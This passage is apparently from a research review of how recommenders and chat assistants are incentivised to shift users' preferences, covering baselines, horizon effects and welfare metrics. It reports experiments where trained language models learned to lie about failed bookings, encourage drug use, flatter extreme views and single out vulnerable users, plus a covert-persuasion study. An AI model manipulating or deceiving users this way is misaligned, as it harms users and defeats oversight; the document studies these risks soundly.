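Matching the average is not enough either. In the two-topic feed, random recommendations keep the average steady but move each individual by half a point every session, which doing nothing would not. If designers treat random recommendations as the inaction policy, only random recommendations pass, because every item moves the user by half a point. A usable version would have to tolerate small differences, and half a point per session might look small enough to allow.

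### A veto for every version of the user

Tutors and therapists are useful largely because they change people. Carroll and colleagues therefore propose another rule, which permits influence as long as every version of the user considers the system at least as good as nothing. For each mental state θ, let

EU_θ(π) = E_π[Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)].

This is the total that version θ would give the whole interaction, including the parts when the user is in some other state. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

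EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ,

where Θ contains every mental state that some policy could bring about. Inaction always passes this test, so the rule needs a way to prefer something better where it exists. The authors use Pareto efficiency. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that no other passing policy improves on for some version without making it worse for another.

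In Bob's case, suppose the system shows conspiracy content at k of H steps, or at k steps on average if it acts randomly. Natural Bob's total is

10(H − k) − 100k = 10H − 110k.

Inaction gives unconverted Bob 10H, so he vetoes every policy with k above zero. Converted Bob's total is −100H + 200k, which rises with every showing, but he can't override the veto. The table gives the totals for ten steps.

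| Policy | Natural Bob's total | Converted Bob's total |
|---|---|---|
| Never shows the content | 100 | −1,000 |
| Shows it once | −10 | −800 |
| Always shows it | −1,000 | 1,000 |

Doing nothing is the only option allowed, even if Bob arrives already converted. Diana's case has the same numbers, so her trainer is never allowed to nudge her to exercise.

The rule allows more when the versions of a person agree. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The system can talk Taylor into either career. The Taylor who becomes a cook and the Taylor who becomes a teacher each prefer their own career, but both of them, and the undecided Taylor, consider staying undecided the worst result. The rule therefore allows the system to encourage either career, and it leaves the choice between them open because neither is better for every version of Taylor.

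An advantage of this approach is that designers never have to weigh natural Bob's −100 against converted Bob's +100, because they compare each version's totals only with that same version's totals under inaction. They do need to know how each version would score things. If people in the same state score alike, designers might learn this by asking people already in each state, such as believers and non-believers.

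However, the rule also gives a veto to versions of the user who would exist only because of manipulation. Suppose the system could show Bob an article on how to check sources. Natural Bob rates the article at +20 and doing nothing at +10, while converted Bob rates them at −150 and −100. Converted Bob's preference for doing nothing is enough for the rule to forbid the article, even if Bob has never believed a conspiracy theory and never will.

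The rule can also be too permissive. In another example from the paper, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so a system can get him to two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. The rule allows this because every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one. Yet Charlie's rating of his situation falls from −1 to −5, mostly because of the anxiety. The anxiety doesn't affect the test's result because each version of Charlie scores both outcomes with the same level of worry. The formalism gives him no way to object to becoming a more anxious person. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score such changes directly.

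The two-topic feed would also pass. If inaction means an empty feed, it earns no clicks, so every version of the user scores any feed at least as highly as the empty one. A system could therefore show topic A in every session, and the user would drift to 82%. Comparing with random recommendations is stricter, because users who would come to prefer B would veto a feed that favours A, so the two topics must appear equally often on average. But a system could satisfy this by tossing a coin once per user and then showing only A or only B, which would take each user to 82% or 22%.

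Both rules exist only as definitions and small worked examples in which the designer knows every version's scoring. When no action passes the veto, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all. That is reasonable advice for Bob, but it would rule out a personal trainer that Diana may be glad of an hour later.

### Using long-term measurements in training

These designs all depend on knowing how people change over months, and developers have little data on that. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, propose collecting it for chat assistants and using it in training. They give the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. In a single conversation this may be curiosity, but over ten weekly sessions it may signal serious risk. A safety check limited to one session at a time can't distinguish the two.

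Their August 2026 paper proposes turning measures of such trends into "enforceable constraints or scalar feedback" for fine-tuning. It also calls for preference data that covers longer periods, and for safeguards that change the assistant's instructions when a measure crosses a danger threshold.

Using a dependence score as feedback would give a system different incentives from using it as a constraint. If the score becomes part of the reward, a far-sighted system gains from lowering it by any means, including teaching users to describe themselves differently. If the score is only a limit, the system gains nothing by lowering it further once the limit is met. Near the limit, though, it has the same incentive to influence what users report.

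Developers could also use the measurements to improve a MONA overseer's forecasts. Studies of people who used other systems, or none, are safe for this because the system in training had no effect on them. But if developers kept refitting the overseer to results from their latest system, they would come close to recreating the retraining loop that can make a myopic system far-sighted.

Researchers have built some of the measuring tools. Psychologists have validated questionnaires on loneliness and well-being, and newer scales cover compulsive chatbot use and emotional attachment to chatbots. The controlled trials that Mitchell and colleagues describe lasted three to twelve weeks, and companies keep most records of ordinary use private. Software can estimate some of these scores from what users write, which would make frequent feedback possible. But a user who never mentions feeling lonely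 may still be lonely, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that estimates without proper validation are only weak approximations. They call for this work but report no system trained on such measurements.

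## Whether longer horizons lead systems to manipulate users

The main objection to training on long-term outcomes is that a far-sighted system has more to gain from manipulating people. Researchers once seemed to disagree. Some recommended myopic systems to prevent manipulation, others described one-step systems that gain from influencing users, and work on YouTube's recommender suggested that a longer horizon could remove some bad incentives. Carroll and colleagues (2024) explained how all of these views could be right.

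### What a longer horizon changes

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes ten sessions to get someone hooked on an app, a system trained on five-session episodes never completes the process, so training can't reinforce the whole plan. A short horizon protects users only against plans that give up reward early to gain more later. The two-topic feed moved its user thirty points with a one-session horizon because the immediate reward was enough to justify each step of the drift.

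With a longer horizon, a system can also score higher by influencing users in ways that reduce reward at first but increase it more later. But a longer horizon can also take in later losses, such as when influenced users lose trust and stop clicking, and then the system scores higher by leaving people alone.

Converting Bob to conspiracy theories is an example of influence that increases total reward only over a long enough horizon. The table shows total real-time reward, which evaluates each step by Bob's preferences at that step, with Bob starting in his natural state.

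| Horizon | Leave Bob alone | Show him the content at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 steps | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

No mixture of the two plans does better at any of these horizons. A system that looks two steps ahead and replans at every step would leave Bob alone for years, but one that looks three steps ahead would convert him immediately. Each further step adds another 90 points to the advantage of converting him.

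Many training set-ups discount later rewards instead of cutting them off, but this doesn't help Bob much. If the interaction never ends, the system earns more total discounted reward by converting him whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.55. Developers who care about later rewards usually choose a value far closer to 1.

### A theorem about users who can change

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a user with two possible mental states, θ₀ and θ₁. The world has finitely many states and no randomness. The user starts in θ₀ and moves permanently to θ₁ if the system takes a particular action in a particular state of the world. The system can reach that state, and it has no other way to change the user.

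Write s₀ for the starting state of the world and s′ for its state just after the change. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step if the system follows policy π forever, starting from s and θ. Let Π₀ be the set of policies that never change the user. Suppose that for some policy π and some ε > 0,

r̄(π, s′, θ₁) − max_{π₀ ∈ Π₀} r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε.

If a changed user can yield more reward per step than an unchanged one ever could, then every policy that maximizes real-time reward changes the user once the horizon is long enough.

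This happens because changing the user brings a fixed loss, while the gain grows with the horizon. Suppose an unchanged user clicks 0.5 times per session, a changed user clicks 0.6 times, and the system loses 4 clicks by making the change. The extra 0.1 clicks per session make up for that loss after 40 sessions, so a system that looks 50 sessions ahead changes the user, while one that looks 30 sessions ahead does not. The proof also uses the fact that a finite world has only finitely many simple policies to beat, so a single horizon is long enough to beat them all.

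The theorem doesn't give the length of that horizon. If making the change lost 4,000 clicks, the system would need 40,000 sessions to regain them, which is more than anyone would have with an app. The theorem also describes the best policy, which training may never find, particularly if the first steps toward it all lose reward. Because the theorem assumes that the change is permanent, it doesn't strictly cover Bob, who recovers if the system does nothing, although much the same arithmetic applies to him.

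More importantly for the choice between remedies, the theorem doesn't distinguish good changes in users from bad ones. It applies equally to a student who comes to enjoy maths and then does more exercises. It shows that real-time reward favours whichever version of the user scores higher, so the incentive is benign only when higher scores go with a better life.

### Clickbait, where the short horizon does the harm

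The condition in the theorem can also fail, as it does with clickbait, which makes users harder to please.

Suppose an honest headline earns 2 points from a trusting user and a misleading one earns 3, but a user who has just been misled gives 0 points for the next item, whatever it is, and then trusts the feed again. A system that looks only one step ahead shows every trusting user clickbait. If the system instead maximizes its total over two steps, opening with clickbait earns 3 + 0 = 3, while opening with an honest headline keeps the user's trust and earns at least 2 + 2 = 4. The system therefore opens with an honest headline, and if it replans at every step, it keeps choosing honest headlines indefinitely.

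But if the episode really ends after two steps, the best plan is an honest headline followed by clickbait, which earns 5 points. The last item's harm to later rewards always falls outside the episode. A real feed would have trouble timing this because sessions end unpredictably, but the example shows that summing rewards over a longer session doesn't by itself remove the problem.

According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube successfully tested the idea that longer horizons would reduce clickbait. They warn that the same change could allow a recommender to discover how to make people addicted, a strategy that takes longer to learn and longer to produce rewards. Whether real recommenders find such strategies remains an open question. But if addicting users becomes rewarding at a shorter horizon than the one at which clickbait stops being rewarding, no horizon avoids both.

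The incentive for even a single kind of influence can appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one constructed example, influencing the user loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving the user alone earns 1 point every step. Influence is the better plan only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A developer who cut the horizon from 20 steps to 10 as a precaution would therefore create an incentive to influence the user.

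### Letting the changed user judge

All these sums use real-time reward, which is appealing because the person living through a moment seems best placed to judge it. Carroll and colleagues give a counterexample in which influencing a user earns more real-time reward than inaction, even though both the original and changed versions of the user want the system to do nothing. The original version rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the changed version rates them at 25 and 20. Over ten steps, inaction earns 50 points. Influencing the user for nine steps and then stopping earns 185, because the changed version scores both options higher.

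A defender could reply that the numbers must be wrong, because Bob would rate the first showing far below −100 if he truly dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist. According to the paper, natural Bob would then have to increase his penalty every time the horizon grew, and influenced Bob could raise his own ratings in response, so the two could keep adjusting their scores indefinitely. The scores would then reflect bargaining between the two versions of Bob rather than what each thinks of the content.

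*Final reward* goes further, by letting the user at the end judge everything that happened:

E[Σₜ R_{θ_H}(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)],

where θ_H is the user's mental state after the last step. The idea behind it is that people often judge better in hindsight. It works well for clickbait, since the disillusioned reader rates the misleading headline and marks it down.

For Bob it is much worse than real-time reward. If the system converts him in a single step, the converted Bob scores that step at +100, compared with +10 for leaving him alone. The initial loss of 100 points, which protected him at short horizons, disappears because the preferences he had before conversion no longer count. The system therefore converts him at every horizon, however short.

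The 2024 paper gives a milder case. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than nagging her about her diet. It soothes her, and she ends up eating badly and feeling content, an outcome that might have horrified her when she made the request.

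In the authors' view, standard training of language models on human comparisons resembles final reward because raters judge a reply after reading it. It can also count as myopic because it usually covers one reply at a time. A chat assistant can therefore have a very short horizon and still gain from persuasion that works before the reply is rated.

### What training has produced

The early evidence came from simulations, such as the news recommenders that Krueger and colleagues trained in 2020 with and without their outer loop. Across 20 pairs of runs, recommenders trained with the loop became accurate sooner and shifted users' interests more. At equal accuracy, the loop caused extra drift only when recommenders were more than about 60% accurate, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly capable before it exploits such an incentive. The researchers had built the drift into the simulation,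 so the result was about how training could amplify it. Q-learning, a common learning method, also failed their prisoner's dilemma test in three of five runs without any outer loop.

The most direct comparison of horizons came from the simulated recommender described earlier, with and without a preference penalty, where the far-sighted version moved users further than the short-sighted one. The best-known experiment with language models used short horizons. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. After each round of conversations, training made the model more likely to produce replies like the highly rated ones and less likely to produce replies like the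 low-rated ones.

| Simulated setting | Replies per conversation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 1 | Encourage habits such as drug use |
| Help with a booking that fails | 2 | Claim the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky act | 2 | Leave out the bad consequences |
| Political questions | 1 | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

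The model had already gone through safety training, and its replies were mostly unproblematic at first. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and larger models of up to 27 billion parameters developed it too.

In these first runs, every simulated user would reward bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore made only a small share of users vulnerable and had the rest give high ratings to sensible advice. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. It distinguished the two groups by their background descriptions, which implied traits such as gullibility or independence. The targeting still emerged when the descriptions of vulnerable users contained no mention of gullibility, so the model needed only some cue that correlated with users' ratings.

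Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into training did little, even when they made up 75% of the data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings, but in the booking task it led the model to stop lying about the booking and instead discourage users from making one, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was worse at detecting this behavior.

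Standard tests would not have caught the problem either. Scores on tests for flattery and toxic language often barely changed after training, and they did not change at all when 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding safety examples improved the scores without making the therapy model much less harmful, so a developer who relied on them might have released it with more confidence.

The simulated ratings are the weakest part of the study. For instance, users who took the risky action always had a good experience and then rated the conversation more highly, which the researchers call unrealistic. They reply that the training needs only a small minority of real users to rate replies this way. That seems plausible for people who want encouragement to drink or to stop taking medication, though a simulation can't show how many there are.

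These results don't show that a longer horizon increases harm. The researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training was unstable, and harm didn't increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They suspected that their training method was too weak for horizons that long, and they expected manipulation to become more effective as methods improved. Their forecast is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't confirm it.

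A longer horizon might have prevented some of the behaviour. A user who arrives at the airport without a ticket will rate the assistant much lower than they did when it said the booking had gone through. Training on the later rating would penalize the lie. It would help less when the assistant talked the user out of the trip, because that user may never find out that the booking system had failed.

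There is less evidence from deployed systems. Anderson and colleagues take OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates as a sign that optimizing for short-term approval can go wrong outside the laboratory. They also cite reports of assistants that kept affirming users' increasingly strange beliefs even when the users voiced doubts. These cases fit what Williams and colleagues found, and the suspected cause is again a reward that comes too early. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether longer horizons lead to more manipulation. For such a test, developers would train one assistant on ratings of single sessions and another on outcomes a month later, then measure how much each influences its users.

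### From incentive to effect

A system may never exert the influence its objective rewards, for instance because users won't listen or the subject never comes up. Frontier models can persuade people when someone arranges the conversation. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven of them on 19,145 people and found that they were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But in such studies, the researchers choose the subject and instruct the model to change participants' minds.

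Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested hidden persuasion by a chatbot that people were using for their own purposes in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose assistant and gave 3,160 registered voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally. The others used an unmodified assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

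| Form of persuasion | Shift in attitude | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The one-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, so some of the 21 points may fade.

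Lack of opportunity explains part of the gap. The assistant raised the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks it had reached a third of its targets, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to the app. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered the argument.

The covert arguments also had little effect on the people who received them. Among people who received at least one because of the instructions, the estimated shift was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as people whose chats offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The covert passages that named the policy had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

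This is good evidence against assuming that because a survey finds people persuaded after an hour, their opinions will gradually be taken over. The weekly surveys showed no sign of an effect building up over time. At least for policy opinions, this is a reason not to expect eight weeks of hidden argument to work like the two-topic feed, which shifted opinions by half a point per session.

It is much weaker evidence about a system optimized to influence its users. A written instruction limited the assistant to one mention per relevant session, and no training rewarded it for changing anyone's mind. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that training for persuasion could make models more effective. A trained system could also learn which openings work on which users, as the model in the booking and therapy simulations did.

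An average can hide that sort of targeting. If a system moved 2% of users by a full standard deviation and left everyone else alone, the average shift would be 0.02 standard deviations. With a standard error of 0.018, the experiment could not have reliably distinguished that shift from zero.

An assistant rewarded for ratings or return visits gains little by changing users' views on basic income, but it can gain by changing how they feel about their own decisions and about the assistant. Users bring up those subjects themselves, so the assistant doesn't have to wait weeks for an opening, as the covert assistant did. For example, a user might ask every evening whether a love interest who hasn't replied is just busy.

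Users' reactions in the experiment give some support to the view that longer horizons discourage manipulation. People with the covert assistant rated it slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were somewhat less inclined to keep using it or recommend it. If they acted on those reactions, a system trained on retention over months would lose reward for clumsy persuasion, much as it would for clickbait. But during the eight weeks they sent about as many messages as everyone else, so a company tracking usage would have seen no drop yet.

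## Which preference path should count as safe

No choice of horizon reliably prevents manipulation, so developers may still want to limit influence directly. Penalties and path-specific objectives both do this by comparing the user with a baseline, such as the user as they were at signup or as they would be now without the system. Designers have to choose the baseline, and their choice can determine whether the comparison reveals a harmful shift.

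In the two-topic feed, the user's interest in topic A rises from 52% to 82% over 60 sessions. The table shows the size of that shift relative to each of four candidate safe paths.

| Safe path | What designers have to observe or simulate | Interest in A at the end of the path | Apparent shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | The user's tastes on arrival | 52% | 30 points |
| Random recommendations | How the user would respond to a random feed | 52% if the catalogue is balanced, 64% if 70% of it is about A | 30 or 18 points |
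| Forecast of usual drift | A rule for how tastes change over time | 82% if the rule comes from earlier users of the same feed | 0 points |
| Inaction | What the user would do without the feed | 52% if nothing replaced it, 82% if they used a similar rival | 30 or 0 points |

### Keeping the preferences a user arrived with

The simplest candidate is the user's initial preferences. If a system scores everything by those, changing the user's preferences can't raise its score, which seems to remove the incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this objective *initial reward* and show that it can trap people in their initial preferences, a problem they call reward lock-in.

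Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he arrives. His initial preferences favour conspiracy content, so the system shows it to him. If he returned to his natural state anyway, perhaps after talking with a friend, the system would convert him again, even though natural Bob rates being converted at −100. A one-step system that used his current preferences would then leave him alone.

Asking Bob again from time to time might not help, because he will keep saying that he wants more conspiracy content as long as he is a conspiracy theorist.

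Lock-in can also mean stopping people from trying things. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a person works with a robot and comes to enjoy whichever job they do. A player who at first likes only delivering finished dishes might drop an onion into a pot while crossing the kitchen, because it helps the team. In the model, doing this once divides their preferences evenly between the two jobs. They would then deliver fewer dishes, which is worse by their initial preferences, so a robot trained on initial reward earns more reward by keeping them away from the onions.

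Initial preferences also go out of date. If someone joined a video service at 15, the service would still score their recommendations by their teenage tastes when they were 30.

### The path a user would have followed anyway

A path that changes over time avoids some of this. *Natural-shifts reward*, also from the 2024 paper, scores each moment by the preferences the user would probably have had by then without the system. If Bob arrives converted but would have recovered by himself by the next step, the system shows him conspiracy content once and then stops.

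However, a system with this objective won't help people improve on their natural path. Left alone, Diana stays tired on the couch, and when she is tired she rates a nudge to exercise at −100, so a personal trainer with this objective never nudges her.

It can also hide damage the system does. In the earlier clickbait example, honest headlines earn 2 points each, while misleading ones earn 3 but cause the next item to earn 0. If the reader would have kept trusting an honest site, the system scores every headline as that trusting reader would. It therefore shows only clickbait, which it scores at 3 points each. The scores from real readers alternate between 3 and 0, averaging 1.5, when honest headlines would have earned 2 each. Carroll and colleagues find that initial reward and natural-shifts reward both favour clickbait in their version of this example.

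Designers can't observe a preference path that the user didn't take, so they need a substitute for it. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues started from an ideal user who could consider every available item and fully control how their own tastes developed. No such users exist, so the researchers settled for random recommendations, which at least take the choice of items away from the system.

But a random feed still reflects its catalogue. Suppose A is crash diets and 70% of the items are about A. On average, each random session raises the user's interest in crash diets by 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2 points, or 12 points over 60 sessions. The path treated as natural ends at 64%, and anyone who uploads enough crash-diet videos can push it higher.

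Forecasting a user's usual drift requires a rule for how tastes tend to change, but not a random feed. Farquhar and colleagues could write such a rule because they knew how their simulated users worked. A company would probably fit one to logs of people who were already using its feed. If earlier users of the two-topic feed gained half a point per session, the forecast for a new user would end at 82%, and the whole drift would look normal. Refitting the rule to the latest logs would make this worse, because the safe path would then include whatever drift the current system caused.

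### Derek's ambition to be a poet

Some cases go wrong whichever of these paths designers use for scoring. In one, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants to be a poet but has never pursued it. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would come to hate it.

In the paper, unhappy Derek scores each step of life as a poet at −10. Suppose ambitious Derek would score it at +10, and both would score his old life at 0. Ten steps as a poet then total +100 by his initial preferences and −100 by the preferences he has as a poet. A system trained on initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. It gains nothing from the change in his preferences, but they change anyway because living as a poet makes him stop wanting that life.

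Using a preference path that changes over time doesn't help. If left alone, Derek never tries poetry and so remains ambitious, and a forecast of his usual drift would probably give the same result. The natural-shifts reward therefore also pushes him into poetry.

Giving Derek's current preferences some weight helps only if the weight is large enough. Under the equal-weight penalty from the 2022 paper, each step as a poet scores −10 by his current preferences and +10 by each of the two safe paths. The total is +10, compared with 0 for his old life, so the system still encourages him. It would stop only if the two safe paths together carried less than half of the total weight, instead of two thirds. But the heavier penalties that make things worse for Derek also protect Bob. The safe paths need more than 45% of the total weight before a far-sighted system stops gaining from Bob's conversion,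 and about 65% before a one-step system lets him recover.

A system would leave Derek alone if its designers used the path to limit how his preferences can change, instead of using it to score his life. Constrained real-time reward does this by requiring his preferences to develop as they would if the system did nothing. The veto rule also protects him, since unhappy Derek would object.

Someone could reasonably reply that Derek cares more about writing poems than being happy, and that a good assistant would help him. Carroll and colleagues accept that their verdicts on such cases are value judgements that readers may reject.

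### Baselines that reward undoing things

Researchers faced a similar choice when they tried to build robots that do a job without disturbing their surroundings. A common method penalizes differences between the current state of the world and a baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested several baselines in small simulated worlds.

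One of these worlds is a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A robot earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, while a dish of sushi moves along the belt towards a customer who will eat it. The robot can reach the goal just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Suppose the baseline is the room's starting state, and the robot loses 8 points if the sushi is gone and 2 if it has only moved. The robot then ends with 42 points if it lets the customer eat and 48 if it knocks the dish off the belt, so it stops the customer from eating.

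The penalty sizes here are invented, but the researchers did observe this behaviour. On a scale where 1 is the intended behaviour and 0 is taking the dish, a robot with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline, the robot scored 0 under two of the three ways of measuring the difference. A recommender makes the same mistake if it hides cooking videos because a friend has taught the user to cook.

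Comparing with inaction fixes this, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it can reward a system for undoing its good work. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from disposal. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would be gone, so it incurs a penalty for as long as the vase survives. It may therefore rescue the vase, collect the reward and then throw the vase away. Similarly, a maths tutor might get a student through an exam and then reduce its penalty by putting the student off maths, because without the tutor the student would never have liked it.

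Turner and colleagues proposed *stepwise inaction*, which compares each action with doing nothing from the current state. The robot is penalized once for the rescue and gains nothing by reversing it.

This fix has a serious drawback when preferences shift gradually. Suppose the two-topic feed is penalized for each point the user's interest moves. If movement is measured against doing nothing at that moment, showing A and showing B each move the user half a point and carry the same penalty, so the feed keeps showing A and the user drifts to 82%. If movement is measured from the initial 52%, the penalties differ once the user reaches 52.5%, because another A would leave them a full point away and a B would bring them back. A penalty slightly above 0.05 clicks per point is then enough to make even a one-session feed alternate between the topics.

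According to Turner and colleagues, the starting-state baseline assumes that the world was in good order when the system found it, the inaction baseline assumes that the processes already under way are good, and the stepwise inaction baseline assumes that those processes readjust well after each action. Applied to users, the last assumption is that people and those around them will correct a bad influence as it happens, which is doubtful when the influence is only half a point per session.

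Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a system is often right to undo its own effects. A robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it behind itself, or the wind may knock over a vase indoors. They distinguish changes made on the way to a goal, which a system should be free to undo, from the results that made the task worth doing. By that standard, a feed should reverse an appetite for crash diets that it caused by accident, but a tutor should not reverse a love of maths. They knew of no baseline that made this distinction. To build one for users, designers would have to decide which changes in a person were the purpose of the system, which is the kind of judgement that defining a safe path was supposed to avoid.

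*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the penalty from Turner and colleagues and adjusts its weight during use to give guarantees about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This helps designers decide how heavily to penalize a departure from the baseline, but they still need a suitable baseline and a way to recognize an undesirable outcome.

### What doing nothing means for an assistant or a feed

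Even a robot can't always stand still safely. If a system is driving a car, doing nothing will probably cause a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that such a system would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) accepts that the default may be bad. Its baseline represents what happens without the system's intervention, so that the system isn't held responsible for outcomes it didn't cause. This use of a baseline is sensible, but it doesn't make the default path safe. Suppose a chat assistant's user would have stopped taking their medication even without the assistant. Comparing the paths with and without the assistant shows that it didn't cause this, but a penalty on the difference gives it no reason to help.

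For someone who has consulted an assistant every day for two years, inaction could mean that the assistant stays silent when they write, which would itself be a large intervention. It could also mean that the assistant never existed, in which case they might have asked a friend, searched the web or used a rival assistant. A lonely user who turned to a friend could become a very different person from one who turned to a rival assistant. Krakovna and colleagues mention a similar distinction between a system that nobody ever switched on and one that is running but takes no action.

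Feeds have the same problem. Carroll and colleagues report that researchers studying how social media algorithms amplify content have compared them with newest-first order, other recommenders, random recommendations and no platform at all. Newest-first order is perhaps the most common choice, but it still reflects the feed's influence. The old feed may have suggested many of the accounts a person follows, and their owners may have learned to write what it promotes. The comparison also depends on whether designers imagine switching the feed off for one person or for everyone. If it is off for only one person, their friends will still talk about the crash diets they see there.

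Two large experiments described earlier provide real data from randomized comparisons. Kalra's study in India compared personalized posts with random ones, and Velez and colleagues compared an assistant that had hidden instructions with an unmodified one. Random assignment makes these comparisons trustworthy for the groups as a whole, but neither experiment measured how people would have developed without any feed or assistant.

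Carroll and colleagues think the idea of an inaction policy is still useful for analysis. They advise extra caution about influence when inaction is especially hard to define. This advice seems right, and it applies to most chat assistants.

### When something other than taste has changed

Even with an agreed safe path, designers have to infer preferences from behaviour using an assumed model of how people choose. If something else about the person changes, designers using that model can mistake it for a change in preferences.

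Suppose a user likes gardening videos one unit more than cooking videos and chooses from an evenly divided slate. Under the choice rule from the 2022 paper, with β = 1, they pick gardening about 73% of the time. β can change while their taste stays the same. If they are tired and click more carelessly, so that β falls to 0.5, they pick gardening 62% of the time, and a designer who assumes that β is still 1 will conclude that their preference for gardening over cooking has halved. If habit makes their choices more consistent and β rises to 2, they pick gardening 88% of the time, and the preference seems to have doubled.

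The 2024 paper gives other examples of this kind of error. A method that assumes people choose well might infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose. It might also infer that someone who refuses food right after breakfast has changed their preferences, when they are only full.

The safe path requires a further inference, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the system. Carroll and colleagues sketch a way to use data from many people to estimate how preferences change, assuming that people in the same mental state respond in the same way. If two users look alike in the data but one is much more easily drawn into conspiracy theories, the estimated path will be wrong for at least one of them.

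Changes in belief are a particular problem for chat assistants. Suppose a user asks about a crash diet, and the assistant explains that people often regain the weight. The user loses interest in the diet but wants to be healthy as much as before. A method that treats this as a preference shift would penalize the assistant for giving useful information. Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers could score outcomes as the user would if their beliefs were correct, so that a system couldn't gain by deceiving them. Designers could consult the medical evidence about the diet, but it would be much harder to establish whether a user's partner still loves them.

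## Whether long-term measures capture users' welfare

Developers who train on long-term outcomes don't need a safe path, but they do need a numerical measure of users' welfare. Training will raise that number, whatever it measures. The signals in use fall into four groups, and each can rise while users become worse off.

| Signal | What it tracks | How it can rise while users are worse off |
|---|---|---|
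| Return visits and active days | Whether people come back | They come back because they can't stop, or because they have nobody else to talk to |
| Surveys about content | What people think of an item they have just seen | Their tastes have moved towards whatever the feed shows |
| Stated preferences and controls | What people ask for | A user whom the feed has changed asks for more of the same |
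| Follow-up measures of well-being | How people say they feel weeks or months later | They have come to expect less, or the unhappiest have stopped answering |

### Return visits and active days

Most industrial work on long-term value measures whether people come back. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022) explained that researchers were still working out what a good long-term experience was, so the team studied one part of it, return visits. Because a single recommendation has little bearing on whether someone returns months later, they searched logs for behaviour that predicted more frequent visits within five months and rewarded a recommender for producing that behaviour.

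Pinterest, where people save pictures to personal boards, runs a recent system of this kind. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) describes how its ranking model was trained to predict whether a user would save an item and then go back to it. In a two-month test on 24 million users, this raised the number of active users by 0.1%. The system now serves more than 500 million people, so even a small percentage increase can mean many people.

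Deliberately returning to a saved recipe seems a better sign of value than a click, because the user has chosen it twice, but the system also counted a revisit when the user merely scrolled past the saved item again on the same day. About 26% of saves led to a revisit of this kind, while only 9% led to a tap on the item within a week. The team also found that people who revisited sooner were active on more days in the following month, but warned that active people may just return sooner. The experiment shows that the system brought more people back, but nobody asked them whether they were glad of it.

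A second Pinterest team, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), set out to optimize "long-term user value" in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. They looked at people who had been active on at most one day in each of the past two weeks, and counted a success if someone was active on at least three days in each of the next two, as about 4% were. This definition would include both someone who has found a good source of ideas for redecorating a flat and someone who has just acquired a compulsive habit.

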